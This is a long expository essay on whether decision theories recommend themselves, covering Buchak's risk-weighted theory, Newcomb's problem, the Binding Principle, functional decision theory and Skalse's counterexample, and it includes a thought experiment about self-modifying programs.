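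A defender might instead blame the investor's inability to make binding commitments. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for people who cannot bind themselves. Meacham shows that this principle would excuse causal and evidential decision theory for failing to recommend themselves, but argues that we should reject it. The principle would also excuse Buchak's theory, since an investor who could bind themselves would commit to Safe. But they would be committing in order to stop themselves from following their own theory, so the conflict would remain.

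### Whether the theory was meant for such choices

Defenders could limit the theory to ordinary, first-order choices. It would then not evaluate picking strategies, so it could not forbid its own. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that proponents present these theories as applying to any decision for which a person has the required credences, utilities and attitudes to risk. Every choice between picking strategies also matches an ordinary choice, as the instructions to the broker match Allais's lotteries, so defenders would have to explain why the theory ranks the lotteries but not the instructions.

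Under this restriction, Buchak would also have to give up her reply about Jacob's two bets, which was that someone who expects both offers should compare whole plans. A plan that covers two offers is similar to a strategy that covers two possible offers, so it is hard to see why the theory should apply to one and not the other.

### Whether to change how people update

Another reply concerns what a person should believe after learning which problem they face. The examples assume that the problem a person faces is no evidence about the state of the world. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for updating, a person who learns something adopts the credences they previously had conditional on it, so learning which problem they face leaves their credences in the states unchanged.

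Defenders of Buchak's theory have some reason to question the rule. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow point out that several of the usual arguments for the rule assume that rational people maximize expected utility. Without the rule, a person who learned which problem had arisen could change their credences so that the theory required the picks they preferred in advance. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that defenders could give up the rule, but call this "a significant bullet to bite".

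In the investment example, the investor starts with a credence of 10/11, or about 0.91, that the company will survive. For someone whose credence in its survival is q, Risky is worth 2q² and Safe is worth 1, so they prefer Safe only if q is below about 0.71. To follow the strategy they preferred in advance, the investor must therefore lower their credence by at least 0.2 just because someone has offered them the choice.

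Now suppose the investor would have received nothing, instead of £1m, if the choice had not arisen. The theory then favours an instruction to pick Risky, so the investor can keep their original credence. Their confidence in the company would therefore have to depend on what they would have received without the offer, even though that amount has nothing to do with the company's prospects.

The £10 bet on Paolini gives an even stranger result. Verity, whose credence in a win is 1/3, would rather never buy the bet than buy it at every price up to some limit. With her risk function p², she would decline it at 10p only if her credence were 0.1 or lower. The cheaper the bet, the less confident of a win she would have to be to decline it, even though the price is no evidence about the match.

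### Whether the examples are too contrived

Pettigrew and his co-authors chose the 11% chance and the £1m in the investment example to match Allais's lotteries. A defender of the theory can object that hardly anyone has such beliefs about the choices they will face. Pettigrew and his co-authors agree that the beliefs are odd. Someone might hold them by coincidence, or because an opponent is tossing a biased coin to decide what to offer. But people usually think that many different problems might arise. If the theory recommends itself to someone with those broader expectations, it is not clear why it should matter that it would not recommend itself to someone with different expectations.

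People similarly object that few of us will ever meet the bookmaker in a Dutch book argument. The usual answer is that the bookmaker only illustrates an inconsistency the person already has, such as valuing the same thing differently under two descriptions. Pettigrew and his co-authors suggest that self-undermining might be such an inconsistency. But they can't rely much on this suggestion, since Pettigrew argued in a 2020 book that the mere existence of a losing set of bets does not show that a person is irrational. He then asked how well the person's credences would guide them through a wide range of possible decisions.

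In his 2022 post *Self-recommending decision theories*, Pettigrew applies his complaint about exploitability arguments to his own objection. He finds two equally likely problems for which Buchak's theory does not recommend itself, but concedes that it would be unfair to reject the theory for this, because it might make up for it in other problems. To answer this complaint, he calculates results for wider ranges of problems, but for Buchak's theory the calculations cover only some of the expectations a person might have about which problems they will face.

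How much a failure under strange expectations matters depends on which argument one uses. It may count for little if the aim is to measure how well a theory serves people. The reductio needs only one failure, however unusual, because a correct theory has to be correct for people with unusual beliefs too. But it also relies on the principle about strategies, which defenders of these theories can reject.

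### Turning a sequence into a single choice

The tests in the two previous sections on self-undermining theories use problems much like those in exploitability arguments. Pettigrew and colleagues explain the connection. Suppose a person who faces two problems and follows a theory's picks in both is certain to lose. Now suppose the person will face only one of them, each with probability one half, and must choose a strategy in advance.

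The 2023 draft illustrates this with two problems. In the first, a person chooses between 1 unit of utility for certain and a gamble that yields 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it stays dry. The second is the same except that the gamble yields 0 if it rains and 3 if it stays dry. Maximin requires choosing the certain unit in both problems.

| Picks | Total from both problems, rain | Total from both problems, dry | Average if only one arises, rain | Average if only one arises, dry |
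|---|---|---|---|---|
| The certain unit in each | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The gamble in each | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The averages are half the totals, so if one pair of picks gives a higher total than another in every state, its strategy also has a higher average in every state. In the Ellsberg example, the averages of £5 and £6 come from totals of £10 and £12.

This gives every such sequence a second-order counterpart, but it doesn't guarantee that the theory will undermine itself there. A higher average in every state is not the same as dominance at the second level, where the states also include which problem arises:

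| Strategy | First problem, rain | First problem, dry | Second problem, rain | Second problem, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the certain unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Here neither strategy dominates the other. Maximin still recommends the certain unit, because the worst result of gambling is 0. Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² also does if the probability of rain is one half. Under that theory, always taking the certain unit is worth 1, always gambling is worth 0.75, and gambling in only one of the problems is worth about 0.69. Someone who follows either theory one choice at a time would lose a certain unit in the sequence, but both theories recommend themselves in the second-order version.

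Γ-Maximin undermines itself here if the person's credal set contains every probability of rain from 0 to 1, as it did when a person expected one of two £1 tennis bets. It assigns a value of 1.5 to the strategy of gambling and only 1 to the strategy of taking the certain unit.

It is more reliable to argue in the other direction, from self-undermining to a certain loss. Suppose that before the investor knows whether the choice will arise, someone offers to bind them to Safe for a fee of 0.005 units of utility. Without a commitment, they expect to take Risky if the choice arises, so their prospects are worth 0.9901. Committing is worth 0.995 after the fee, so they pay. But they could have refused to pay and still picked Safe, which would have left them 0.005 better off in every state. The reversal that makes the theory self-undermining therefore also produces a certain loss once someone offers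 to sell a commitment.

### A new argument or dynamic inconsistency restated

Economists call it dynamic inconsistency when a person's plans and later choices conflict in this way even though their tastes haven't changed. Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that two requirements together lead to expected utility theory. One is that people's later choices should match their plans. The other, which Gustafsson also assumes, is that a choice should depend only on what the person can still reach.

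To see how these requirements support Independence, suppose someone prefers a₁ to a₂. There is some chance that they will have to choose between them, and otherwise they will get b. If the choice arises, they can no longer get b, so the second requirement implies that they should pick a₁. The first implies that they should already have planned to do so. They must therefore rank the gamble between a₁ and b above the gamble between a₂ and b, as Independence requires.

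Pettigrew's argument against risk-sensitive theories has the same structure. It assumes that what a theory requires in a problem doesn't depend on which other problems might have arisen, and that a strategy should match the theory's later requirements. Etchart (2002) quotes Mark Machina's definition of static choice, in which "all decisions are irrevocably made before the resolution of any uncertainty". Choosing a binding picking strategy is a static choice, while waiting to choose until the problem arises is not. On one reading, the test only redescribes a familiar conflict between static and non-static choice.

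The known replies also apply here. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects Hammond's second requirement. He thinks a risk a person has already run can still matter to what they choose next, even if nothing came of it. An investor who agreed would pick Safe when the choice arose, because they could have received £1m without facing that choice, and their choice would then match their plan. This reply has the same drawback as resolute choice, which is that it makes the past matter.

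On the other reading, the argument is new because it doesn't depend on a loss. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge the formal connection with Hammond and Machina but say that theirs is "a slightly different philosophical question". The person faces only one ordinary choice, so the argument avoids the dispute about time slices. The theory also supplies the standard by which it is judged, which is why Pettigrew calls the result an "internal critique" in his Oxford lecture. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because exploitability arguments also rely on a standard that their targets accept.

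The conflict can arise at a single time. This matters because a defender of time slices could point out that one person would choose a strategy before learning the problem and an option afterwards. Suppose one follower of Buchak's theory knows that the investments are on offer, while another, with the same attitudes, doesn't yet know. At the same moment, the first would choose Risky for herself and the second would tell the first to choose Safe if she gets the choice. The two differ only in what they know, and the second has already allowed for that difference. This case is harder for the time-slice view, though its defender can still deny that the second person's advice has to match the first's choice.

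In the Allais and Ellsberg examples, the test seems mostly to restate an old problem. The same preferences lead to both the sequences and the second-order decisions, and a defender who can answer one can usually adapt that answer to the other. The calculations over many possible problems add more, because they show whether a theory's conflicts are confined to a few special cases or persist under broader expectations. An argument from one losing sequence cannot show this.

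### Whether sophisticated or resolute choice recommends itself

So far, the test has been applied to a person who will make only one ordinary choice. Someone who faces a sequence of choices also needs a way to combine a decision theory with plans. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will do later and picks the best plan they expect to carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. It is not obvious whether either approach would recommend itself.

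The offer to bind the investor suggests that sophisticated choice may not recommend itself. A sophisticated follower of Buchak's theory pays the fee and gets a result worth 0.995. A resolute follower refuses the offer, picks Safe if the choice arises, and gets a result worth 1. Before the sequence begins, Buchak's theory therefore ranks being resolute above being sophisticated.

Expected utility maximizers can face the same difficulty in infinite sequences. Meacham discusses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If she eats infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Eve treats each decision as independent of the others. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking the next one makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Taking only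 the first 100 pieces would have given her almost 1. Before the offers begin, both causal and evidential decision theory rank that strategy above the one their followers carry out. Pettigrew's proof that expected utility theory recommends itself doesn't cover this case, because the proof concerns a single decision problem.

Resolute choice does better almost by definition. A person who judges ways of choosing at the start will favour one that carries out the plan they rank highest at that point. Eve has no highest-ranked plan, since 101 pieces are better than 100 and so on, but she could settle for a very good one. A person who judges later can reach a different verdict. Once the investments are on offer, Buchak's theory favours Risky, so an investor who was only then deciding how to choose would have a reason not to be resolute.

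A defender of resolute choice therefore has to say when a plan begins. Many choices come as a surprise, so the person has no earlier plan to carry out. They could try to follow the plan they would have made if they had foreseen the choice, but that plan depends on how likely they would have thought the choice was and what they would have expected to get if it didn't arise. In the investment example, they would have planned to choose Safe if they otherwise expected £1m, but Risky if they otherwise expected nothing.

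## Theories that would replace themselves before Newcomb's problem

Someone who knows which decision problem they will face usually has no reason to reject their own theory, because choosing a strategy for a single problem is the same as choosing an option in it. Newcomb's problem is an exception because the predictor responds to how people are going to choose. A strategy adopted early enough can therefore affect what is in the opaque box, but the choice itself comes too late to do so.

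### Before and after the prediction

Suppose again that the predictor is right 90% of the time. Before the predictor examines them, a causal decision theorist can take a pill that will make them take only the opaque box. If they take the pill, the predictor will expect one-boxing with probability 0.9. By the causal calculation, taking the pill is then worth $900,000 and refusing it is worth $101,000, the same values that one-boxing and two-boxing have under evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, they should therefore be willing to pay up to $799,000 for the pill. Once the predictor has acted, however, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it holds, so a causal decision theorist who had taken the pill would now pay up to $1,000 for an antidote.

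Before the prediction, causal decision theory forbids the strategy its followers will carry out, which makes the theory strongly self-undermining. Pettigrew's proof that expected utility theory recommends itself doesn't apply here, because the strategy changes the probability of the state.

Whether a theory would replace itself depends on when the person consults it and how the predictor works. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives the example of a predictor who reads a person's DNA at birth. Nothing the person does later can affect the prediction, so causal decision theory recommends two-boxing at every point in their life. The theory therefore recommends itself, even though its followers still mostly leave with $1,000.

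### When both boxes are transparent

Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing in the standard problem both before and after the prediction, so it recommends itself there. It fails to do so in a variant that Meacham takes from Gibbard and Harper, in which both boxes are transparent but the prizes and the predictor's policy stay the same. Only people whose choice can be predicted correctly may play, which excludes anyone who would take one box if it were empty and both if it were full.

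An evidential theorist who sees the million can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. If they see that the box is empty, they can get $1,000 or nothing. Their choice gives them no evidence about money they can already see, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes in either case. The predictor expects this and usually leaves the box empty. The evidential theorist can work this out before looking. As with the pill, the expected payoff is $900,000 for a strategy of taking one box whatever they see and $101,000 for a strategy of taking both.

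| When the person settles on a strategy for the transparent boxes | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | One box | One box |
| After the prediction, before looking | Both boxes | One box |
| After looking | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Causal decision theory's recommendation changes once the agent can no longer influence the prediction, while evidential decision theory's changes once the agent learns what the prediction was.

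*Functional Decision Theory* points out that an evidential theorist would therefore pay for a blindfold. Wearing it, they would face the ordinary Newcomb problem and take one box, so with this predictor the blindfold is worth up to $799,000 to them. Rhoda similarly turned down free information and a bonus, but her reason was an unusual attitude to risk. The evidential theorist maximizes expected utility, and avoids the information because of what they would do once they had it.

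The same work compares the transparent boxes with a case from Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift into town for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but can tell with 99% accuracy whether it is sincere. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, someone who will pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while someone who won't can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Yet on reaching the town, a follower of either theory sees nothing to gain by paying. Many people who would take both transparent boxes think the traveller should pay, although the two cases have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a reason to distrust intuitions about such cases. People may also be thinking of the debt to the driver, which would be a reason to pay that has nothing to do with prediction.

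### The Binding Principle

Skyrms's 1982 version of the self-recommendation test covers whole sequences of problems, each of which he called a "world". A rule might recommend that a person adopt a conflicting rule for some worlds, but Skyrms wrote, in a passage that Meacham quotes, that "for certain worlds, certain decision rules will be self-recommending".

Meacham sets aside people who expect to forget things, change their values or lapse, and argues that neither of the two standard theories recommends itself to everyone else. Evidential decision theory fails to recommend itself in the case of the transparent boxes, and causal decision theory fails to do so when Satan offers Eve the infinitely divided apple.

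Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne suggest that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle.

Binding, in this sense, gives a person extra options. At each point they can select any complete strategy and receive whatever following it would have brought them. Binding differs from willpower, because someone with perfect willpower who always follows evidential decision theory would still take both transparent boxes. Taking only one would mean breaking with the theory when they saw the money. With the extra options, an evidential theorist commits to one box before looking, and Eve commits to stopping after some finite number of pieces. By each theory's standards, what its followers then do is at least as good as any alternative. On the Binding Principle, failing to recommend itself to people without these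 options doesn't count against either theory.

Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with a similar excuse for causal decision theory. The excuse is that Death in Damascus is no objection to the theory, because it troubles only people who can't choose their city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. But a man with such a coin has an even chance of survival, and a man without one has almost none, so they face different problems. It would be odd to excuse a theory's bad advice in one problem because it gives good advice in another. The ability to bind oneself likewise adds options and creates a different problem.

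He does accept a weaker principle. If no theory could avoid a bad result without binding, the result is no mark against any particular theory. This doesn't help the standard theories, because Meacham can describe a rule that avoids these results. He calls it cohesive decision theory. It values a complete strategy S as

CoEU(S) = sum over all possible worlds w of c₀(w : S) × u₀(w),

where u₀(w) is the utility the person initially gave to w, and c₀(w : S) is their initial credence in w on the supposition that they follow S. Causal and evidential theorists can each interpret the supposition in their own way. The person then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem in front of them, as if they had bound themselves to it at the start.

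The rule has drawbacks, which Meacham acknowledges. In its evidential version, it requires someone looking at a full box and a spare $1,000 to leave the $1,000. It also requires the alcoholic in Meacham's earlier example to go to the bar, even if they will probably drink. And it needs an account of which credences are initial. Meacham's preferred suggestion is to use the credences a person ought to have with no evidence, but then the rule's advice depends on something people may find hard to work out.

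### Programs that can rewrite their own rules

A pill that turns people into one-boxers is far-fetched, but a computer program could make a similar change to itself by editing its own code. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider such a program that follows causal decision theory, and ask whether its designers could safely leave it to correct any faults in how it makes decisions.

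In Soares and Fallenstein's main example, someone is about to copy a program and have it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Under causal decision theory, the program should rewrite itself as a cooperator before it is copied, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, the program can no longer affect what the copy does. If p is its credence that the copy will cooperate, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so under the same theory it should now defect and leave its code unchanged. Soares and Fallenstein call causal decision theory "unstable under reflection" for this reason.

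Designers might not mind if the program replaced its theory with a better one, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that the replacement would keep part of the fault. When the program edited itself, it would adopt the rule of always acting in the way that was best by the causal calculation at that moment. It would then do well against any predictor who examined it after the edit, but as badly as before against any who had examined it before the edit.

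They illustrate this with blackmail. A researcher obtains the program's original code and develops a virus that would cost the program and the researcher $150 million each. Once released, the virus will do this damage unless the program pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident, from studying the code, that the program will pay. The program learns of this while it can still edit itself to refuse. By the causal calculation, an edit made now can't affect what the researcher concludes from the old code, and if the virus does arrive, refusing will cost $50 million more than paying. So the program declines the edit. If it were sure the virus was coming, it would even pay $49 million to prevent someone else from making the edit.

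Yet the researcher could have predicted from the original code whether the program would make the edit, and would have left the program alone if so. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the designers must get the decision theory right themselves. They say that evidential decision theory is unstable in a similar way.

*Functional Decision Theory* argues from this instability that the theory is false. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "we would expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use". They argue that if it is rational to commit to a choice, it should also be rational to make that choice without the commitment, which saves the trouble and expense of arranging one. Under their own theory, a person asks which output of their decision procedure would have the best results, and treats an accurate prediction as depending on that output. Followers of this theory take one box whether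 or not they can see inside, and refuse to pay the blackmailer. They have no reason to commit in advance, because they already act as they would have committed to act.

Some causal theorists accept the mismatch and hold that it can be rational to commit to one course beforehand and prefer another later. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this view to Simon Burgess and, based on a conversation in 2015, to James Joyce. The view is easier to defend for a causal theorist than for the follower of Buchak's theory who tells a broker to pick Safe but would pick Risky in person. In the investment example, each pick has the same value before and after the choice arises, whereas in Newcomb's problem the person can influence the contents of the box before the prediction but not afterwards. A causal theorist can therefore say that they applied the same standard throughout to what they could still bring about.

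### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The appeal to commitment draws on a simpler complaint, that one-boxers end up with more money. Lewis replies for two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the million wasn't there when they chose. He argues that "the riches were reserved for the irrational" and that people aren't irrational for missing a prize they couldn't have gotten. Lewis takes the point from Gibbard and Harper, who observed that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to do well. He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the choice doesn't cause the reward.

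Lewis then asks whether one-boxers have to accept this answer. If a predictor could pre-reward whatever choice is irrational by the evidential standard, they would have to agree that wealth is no sign of rationality. He tries to construct such a predictor and finds that he can't. By the evidential calculation, one-boxing is better if the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes. There are three possibilities:

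- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers. The probability of the million is then close to 1 given one-boxing and close to 0 given two-boxing, which makes one-boxing rational.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor leaves the million for two-boxers, which makes two-boxing rational.
- If the choices tie, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so they don't tie.

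An evidential theorist who expects a large reward for a choice has a reason to make it. A case in which evidential theorists expect to be punished for being rational by their own standard would therefore contradict itself, and any such punishment must come as a surprise. So one-boxers can keep treating their wealth as evidence without contradicting themselves, and Lewis calls the dispute a standoff.

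The standoff holds only if we ask what people expect at the time they choose. With transparent boxes, an evidential theorist expects beforehand that one-boxers will end up richer, but takes both boxes anyway once they can see the money. Meacham therefore counts this case as a real reply to the argument from wealth, along with one that Arntzenius published in 2008. In Arntzenius's case, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win it.

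| The predictor's announcement | Result of betting on the Yankees | Result of betting on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | $1 | $2 |
| "You will lose" | −$2 | −$1 |

Whatever the predictor announces, the table shows a better result for the evidential theorist from betting on the Red Sox, so they do so in every game and can expect to lose 9 × $1 − 1 × $2 = $7 over the series. The causal theorist ignores the announcements, because they have no effect on the games, bets on the Yankees every time, and can expect to win $7. Nobody is trying to reward or punish either theorist, and each bet's payoff depends only on who wins the game. Before the first announcement, evidential decision theory would also have recommended betting on the Yankees throughout.

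The Binding Principle would have weakened both replies. An evidential theorist who could bind themselves would commit to taking only one transparent box before looking, and to betting on the Yankees before the first announcement, and would do well in both cases. A causal theorist whose choice was predicted before their birth would gain nothing from this ability and would still leave with $1,000. Under the principle, wealth would therefore count against causal decision theory alone. Since Meacham rejects the principle, he thinks the argument from wealth gives evidential decision theory no advantage.

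Yudkowsky and Soares answer Lewis's side differently. They agree that somebody could reward people for following a silly theory, and that this would prove nothing. But they argue that saying Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. The predictor also bases the reward only on which boxes it expects people to take, not on how they reason.

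Schwarz gives the fullest recent defence of the two-boxers in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He grants that it can pay to be irrational, but asks what "doing better" means. Someone in front of the transparent boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, whether the million is there or not, so two-boxers always do better than one-boxers who face the same boxes. One-boxers do better only if we also count their tendency to face fuller boxes. Schwarz thinks it can make sense to count this, but that doing so answers a different question, about which rule an engineer should build into an agent meant to do well over its lifetime.

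Schwarz illustrates the difference with a case of blackmail, in which someone can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 and knows that they will never be in such a position again. Under functional decision theory, they should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz finds this "insane", since the demand has already arrived and not receiving it is no longer an option. He admits that he can't prove this to his opponents from premises they share.

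Schwarz also argues that an engineer could get cooperative agents without giving up causal decision theory, by changing what the agents want. Suppose two identical prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess, and that if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who minds the other's sentence as much as their own will count two years in total if both stay silent and ten in every other case, so staying silent is never worse and sometimes better. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would resist blackmail. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation hardly ever arises. This reply works well for people, who do have such motives, but less well for a designer who wants a program to pursue a particular goal and would have to add other goals to protect it from being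 exploited.

### When undermining itself is a fault

Pettigrew and his co-authors assume act-state independence when they argue against self-undermining theories. They therefore treat a theory's failure to recommend itself as a fault only when adopting a strategy has no causal or evidential bearing on the problems the person will face or on the state of the world. The 2023 draft left open how causal and evidential decision theory fare without this assumption. Pettigrew returned to the question at the end of the 2025 lecture, where he raised the worry that all our theories may undermine themselves once act-state independence fails.

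That seems right about the standard theories, and the earlier case of the bookmaker who set prices by what people would pay is an everyday example. Cohesive and functional decision theory are attempts to escape this, so we can't yet conclude that no theory could pass. But if we dropped the restriction, the test would count against expected utility theory as well as its rivals, and the argument against Buchak's theory would be much weaker.

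The restriction has a better justification than convenience. Where a strategy has no influence, all its value comes from what it picks, so a theory that forbids the strategy but requires each of the picks is inconsistent. The pill is worth $799,000 because it changes what is in the box. By the causal calculation, taking one box never does that, so a causal theorist can consistently want to become a one-boxer and still think one-boxing is a mistake. *Functional Decision Theory* uses a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's earlier work that shows causal theorists would not make such commitments indiscriminately. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A causal theorist would accept a binding commitment to one-box if it were offered before the prediction, but would refuse one never to smoke, because giving up smoking would do nothing about the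 lesion.

A recent result supports using influence as the dividing line. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) compares theories by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could make everyone follow them, for example through education. If people's beliefs are accurate and a theory affects how well they do only through the acts it leads to, causal decision theory does at least as well as any theory that has everyone choose the same act. Under these assumptions, that includes evidential decision theory. Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption because the predictor may respond to the theory itself.

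Sjölander calculates how much this matters. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing causal instead of evidential decision theory raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. Everyone gains $1,000 by taking both boxes but loses an average of $1,000,000 × Δ, so causal decision theory is better if Δ is below 0.001. For the predictor in the pill example, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and evidential decision theory is better by $800,000 − $1,000 = $799,000, the price of the pill. If the predictor relies only on traits that a change of theory can't alter, such as age and sex, Δ is 0 and causal decision theory is better by $1,000. A policy-maker therefore can't decide which theory to teach from a predictor's accuracy in the existing population alone.

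So it matters what real predictors would be like. Neal argues that a feasible predictor would use statistical patterns, perhaps in people's school grades or places of birth, and would be only moderately accurate. Adopting a strategy late in life would change little of what such a predictor relies on, although Neal notes that thinking about the problem before the boxes are filled might affect it. Near-perfect prediction, in his view, would require simulating the person's thoughts, and a person who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* puts the advantage of one-boxing at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 for someone who thinks they are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Causal decision theory would then give the same advice before and after the prediction, so an agent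 who follows it would have no reason to replace it. The theory's advice before and after the prediction conflicts most when a predictor responds to people's strategies but gives them no reason to think they might be simulations.

The restriction is still not neutral about everything. Parfit's islander, who becomes someone who ignores threats, benefits from others seeing the change but would suffer from acting on it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds only to what the person is going to take. A causal theorist calls the million a side effect of being a one-boxer. An evidential theorist regards it as part of what makes one-boxing a good choice, and a functional decision theorist regards it as a result of the decision. The restricted test excludes both causal and evidential influence, so it doesn't favor any of these theories, and we can't use it to determine which is right. It is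 also little help to a programmer choosing a rule for software whose code other people can read, because what the software is going to do will often affect which offers and threats it receives.

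## Whether any theory can do best in every problem

A more direct way to choose between causal, evidential and functional decision theory would be to find one whose followers always do at least as well as everyone else. No theory can do this if some problems reward people just for following a different one, so those who hope for such a theory usually consider only "fair" problems. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that no theory can meet this standard even in fair problems.

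### A problem built around a theory

Let X be any decision theory. Someone may take only one of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and whoever filled it first worked out what X recommends in this problem. They left the box empty if X permits taking it and put $2,000 in it if X forbids that. The person choosing knows all this.

Skalse assumes that X always permits at least one option. This leaves three cases, and in each a rival theory could recommend something better.

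| X permits | Opaque box holds | Follower of X gets | Rival recommends | Follower of the rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $0 or $1,000 | Transparent box | $1,000 |

In the last case, a follower of X who takes the transparent box does as well as the rival's follower. (Skalse's paper has this person take the opaque box, but by its own rule that box would be empty.) But X doesn't require taking the transparent box, so following X doesn't guarantee the $1,000. Adding a clause to X that requires taking the transparent box creates a new theory, and someone can fill the boxes according to that theory instead. The opaque box would then hold $2,000, because the new theory forbids taking it.

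If X's advice depends on a person's credences, whoever fills the box can take those into account too. Suppose a causal decision theorist thinks the opaque box holds $2,000 with probability q, so it is worth $2,000q to them. Their theory permits taking the box if q is at least 1/2, so in that case the box is empty, and forbids taking it if q is below 1/2, so in that case the box is full.

An evidential theorist who knows which theory they follow avoids this trap. Taking the opaque box would give them evidence that their theory permits taking it, and therefore that the box is empty. So they take the transparent box and leave $2,000 behind.

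### Whether the problem is unfair

An obvious reply is that the problem is rigged against X. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post about timeless decision theory (a forerunner of functional decision theory), gives a clear example. In a case called Discrimination, the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is empty if the predictor detects that a person follows timeless decision theory, whatever they would choose. The post counts a problem as fair if the reward depends only on what people choose in it, not on how they reach that choice or what they would choose elsewhere.

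By that standard, Skalse's problem is fair, because anyone who takes the opaque box gets the same amount, whatever theory they follow. Whoever fills the box only has to work out what X recommends, which must be possible if people can follow X. They don't have to predict anyone's choice, so they could fill the box once and leave it for a series of strangers.

Newcomb's problem is easier to object to than Skalse's. It requires an accurate predictor, and James Joyce, defending two-boxing, has argued that one-boxers do better only because they get better options. That argument doesn't apply to Skalse's problem, where the same money is available to followers of every theory.

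*Functional Decision Theory* adds to the definition of fairness the condition that the agent's beliefs must be accurate. Under this condition, the causal theorist's loss above would not count against their theory, since no value of q turns out to be right. The evidential theorist's loss would still count, because they can work out that the opaque box is full and still leave it. A functional decision theorist also takes the transparent box, because they expect the opaque one to be empty if their decision procedure selects it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which their theory loses to a rival, but Skalse's problem, when built around functional decision theory, seems to be one.

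Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game in a footnote. Someone has a copy of Fiona, their example of a functional decision theorist, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be fairer to compare Fiona's result with that of Carl, a causal decision theorist, in a game that punishes anyone who acts as Carl does. But they don't know how to find such matching problems in general.

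In Skalse's problem, each theory can face the version built around it. A theory that permits only the transparent box then earns its followers $1,000, and no theory can do better. This comparison defends evidential and functional decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, though, the predictor already builds the problem around whoever is choosing, so the same comparison gives the familiar result that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists reject that comparison, so they can't use it to answer Skalse.

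They could instead exclude every problem in which someone works out what a way of choosing recommends and then sets up the prizes. This would also exclude Newcomb's problem, at least when the predictor simulates the person. Causal theorists might welcome that, but one-boxers would lose their best-known example.

### Whether everyone faces the same problem

Another reply is that followers of X and of its rival don't really face the same problem, so their results aren't comparable. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two people's situations can be equivalent:

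- They are *physically* equivalent if the possible states and actions are the same, and the actions have the same consequences with the same utilities.
- They are *experientially* equivalent if both people observe the same things before choosing.
- They are *epistemically* equivalent if both people give every proposition the same probability when they choose.

In Skalse's problem, the two followers' situations are physically and experientially equivalent. But if the followers know which theories they follow, their situations are not epistemically equivalent, because taking the opaque box is a sign that X permits it for a follower of X but not for a follower of the rival theory. If "the same problem" requires epistemic equivalence, the counterexample fails.

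The same requirement affects Newcomb's problem. A causal and an evidential theorist who know their own theories can each predict their own choice and infer what is probably in the opaque box. They therefore have different credences and, on this view, face different problems, so the evidential theorist's greater wealth no longer shows that one theory does better than the other. If neither can predict their own choice, they may face the same problem. Skalse notes that people may find this result undesirable.

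Joyce's reply for two-boxers suggests a different requirement, which is that the same money must actually be in the boxes.

| What "the same problem" requires | Does Skalse's counterexample survive? | Does the one-boxers' wealth count? |
|---|---|---|
| The same observations | Yes | Yes |
| The same money in the boxes | Yes | No |
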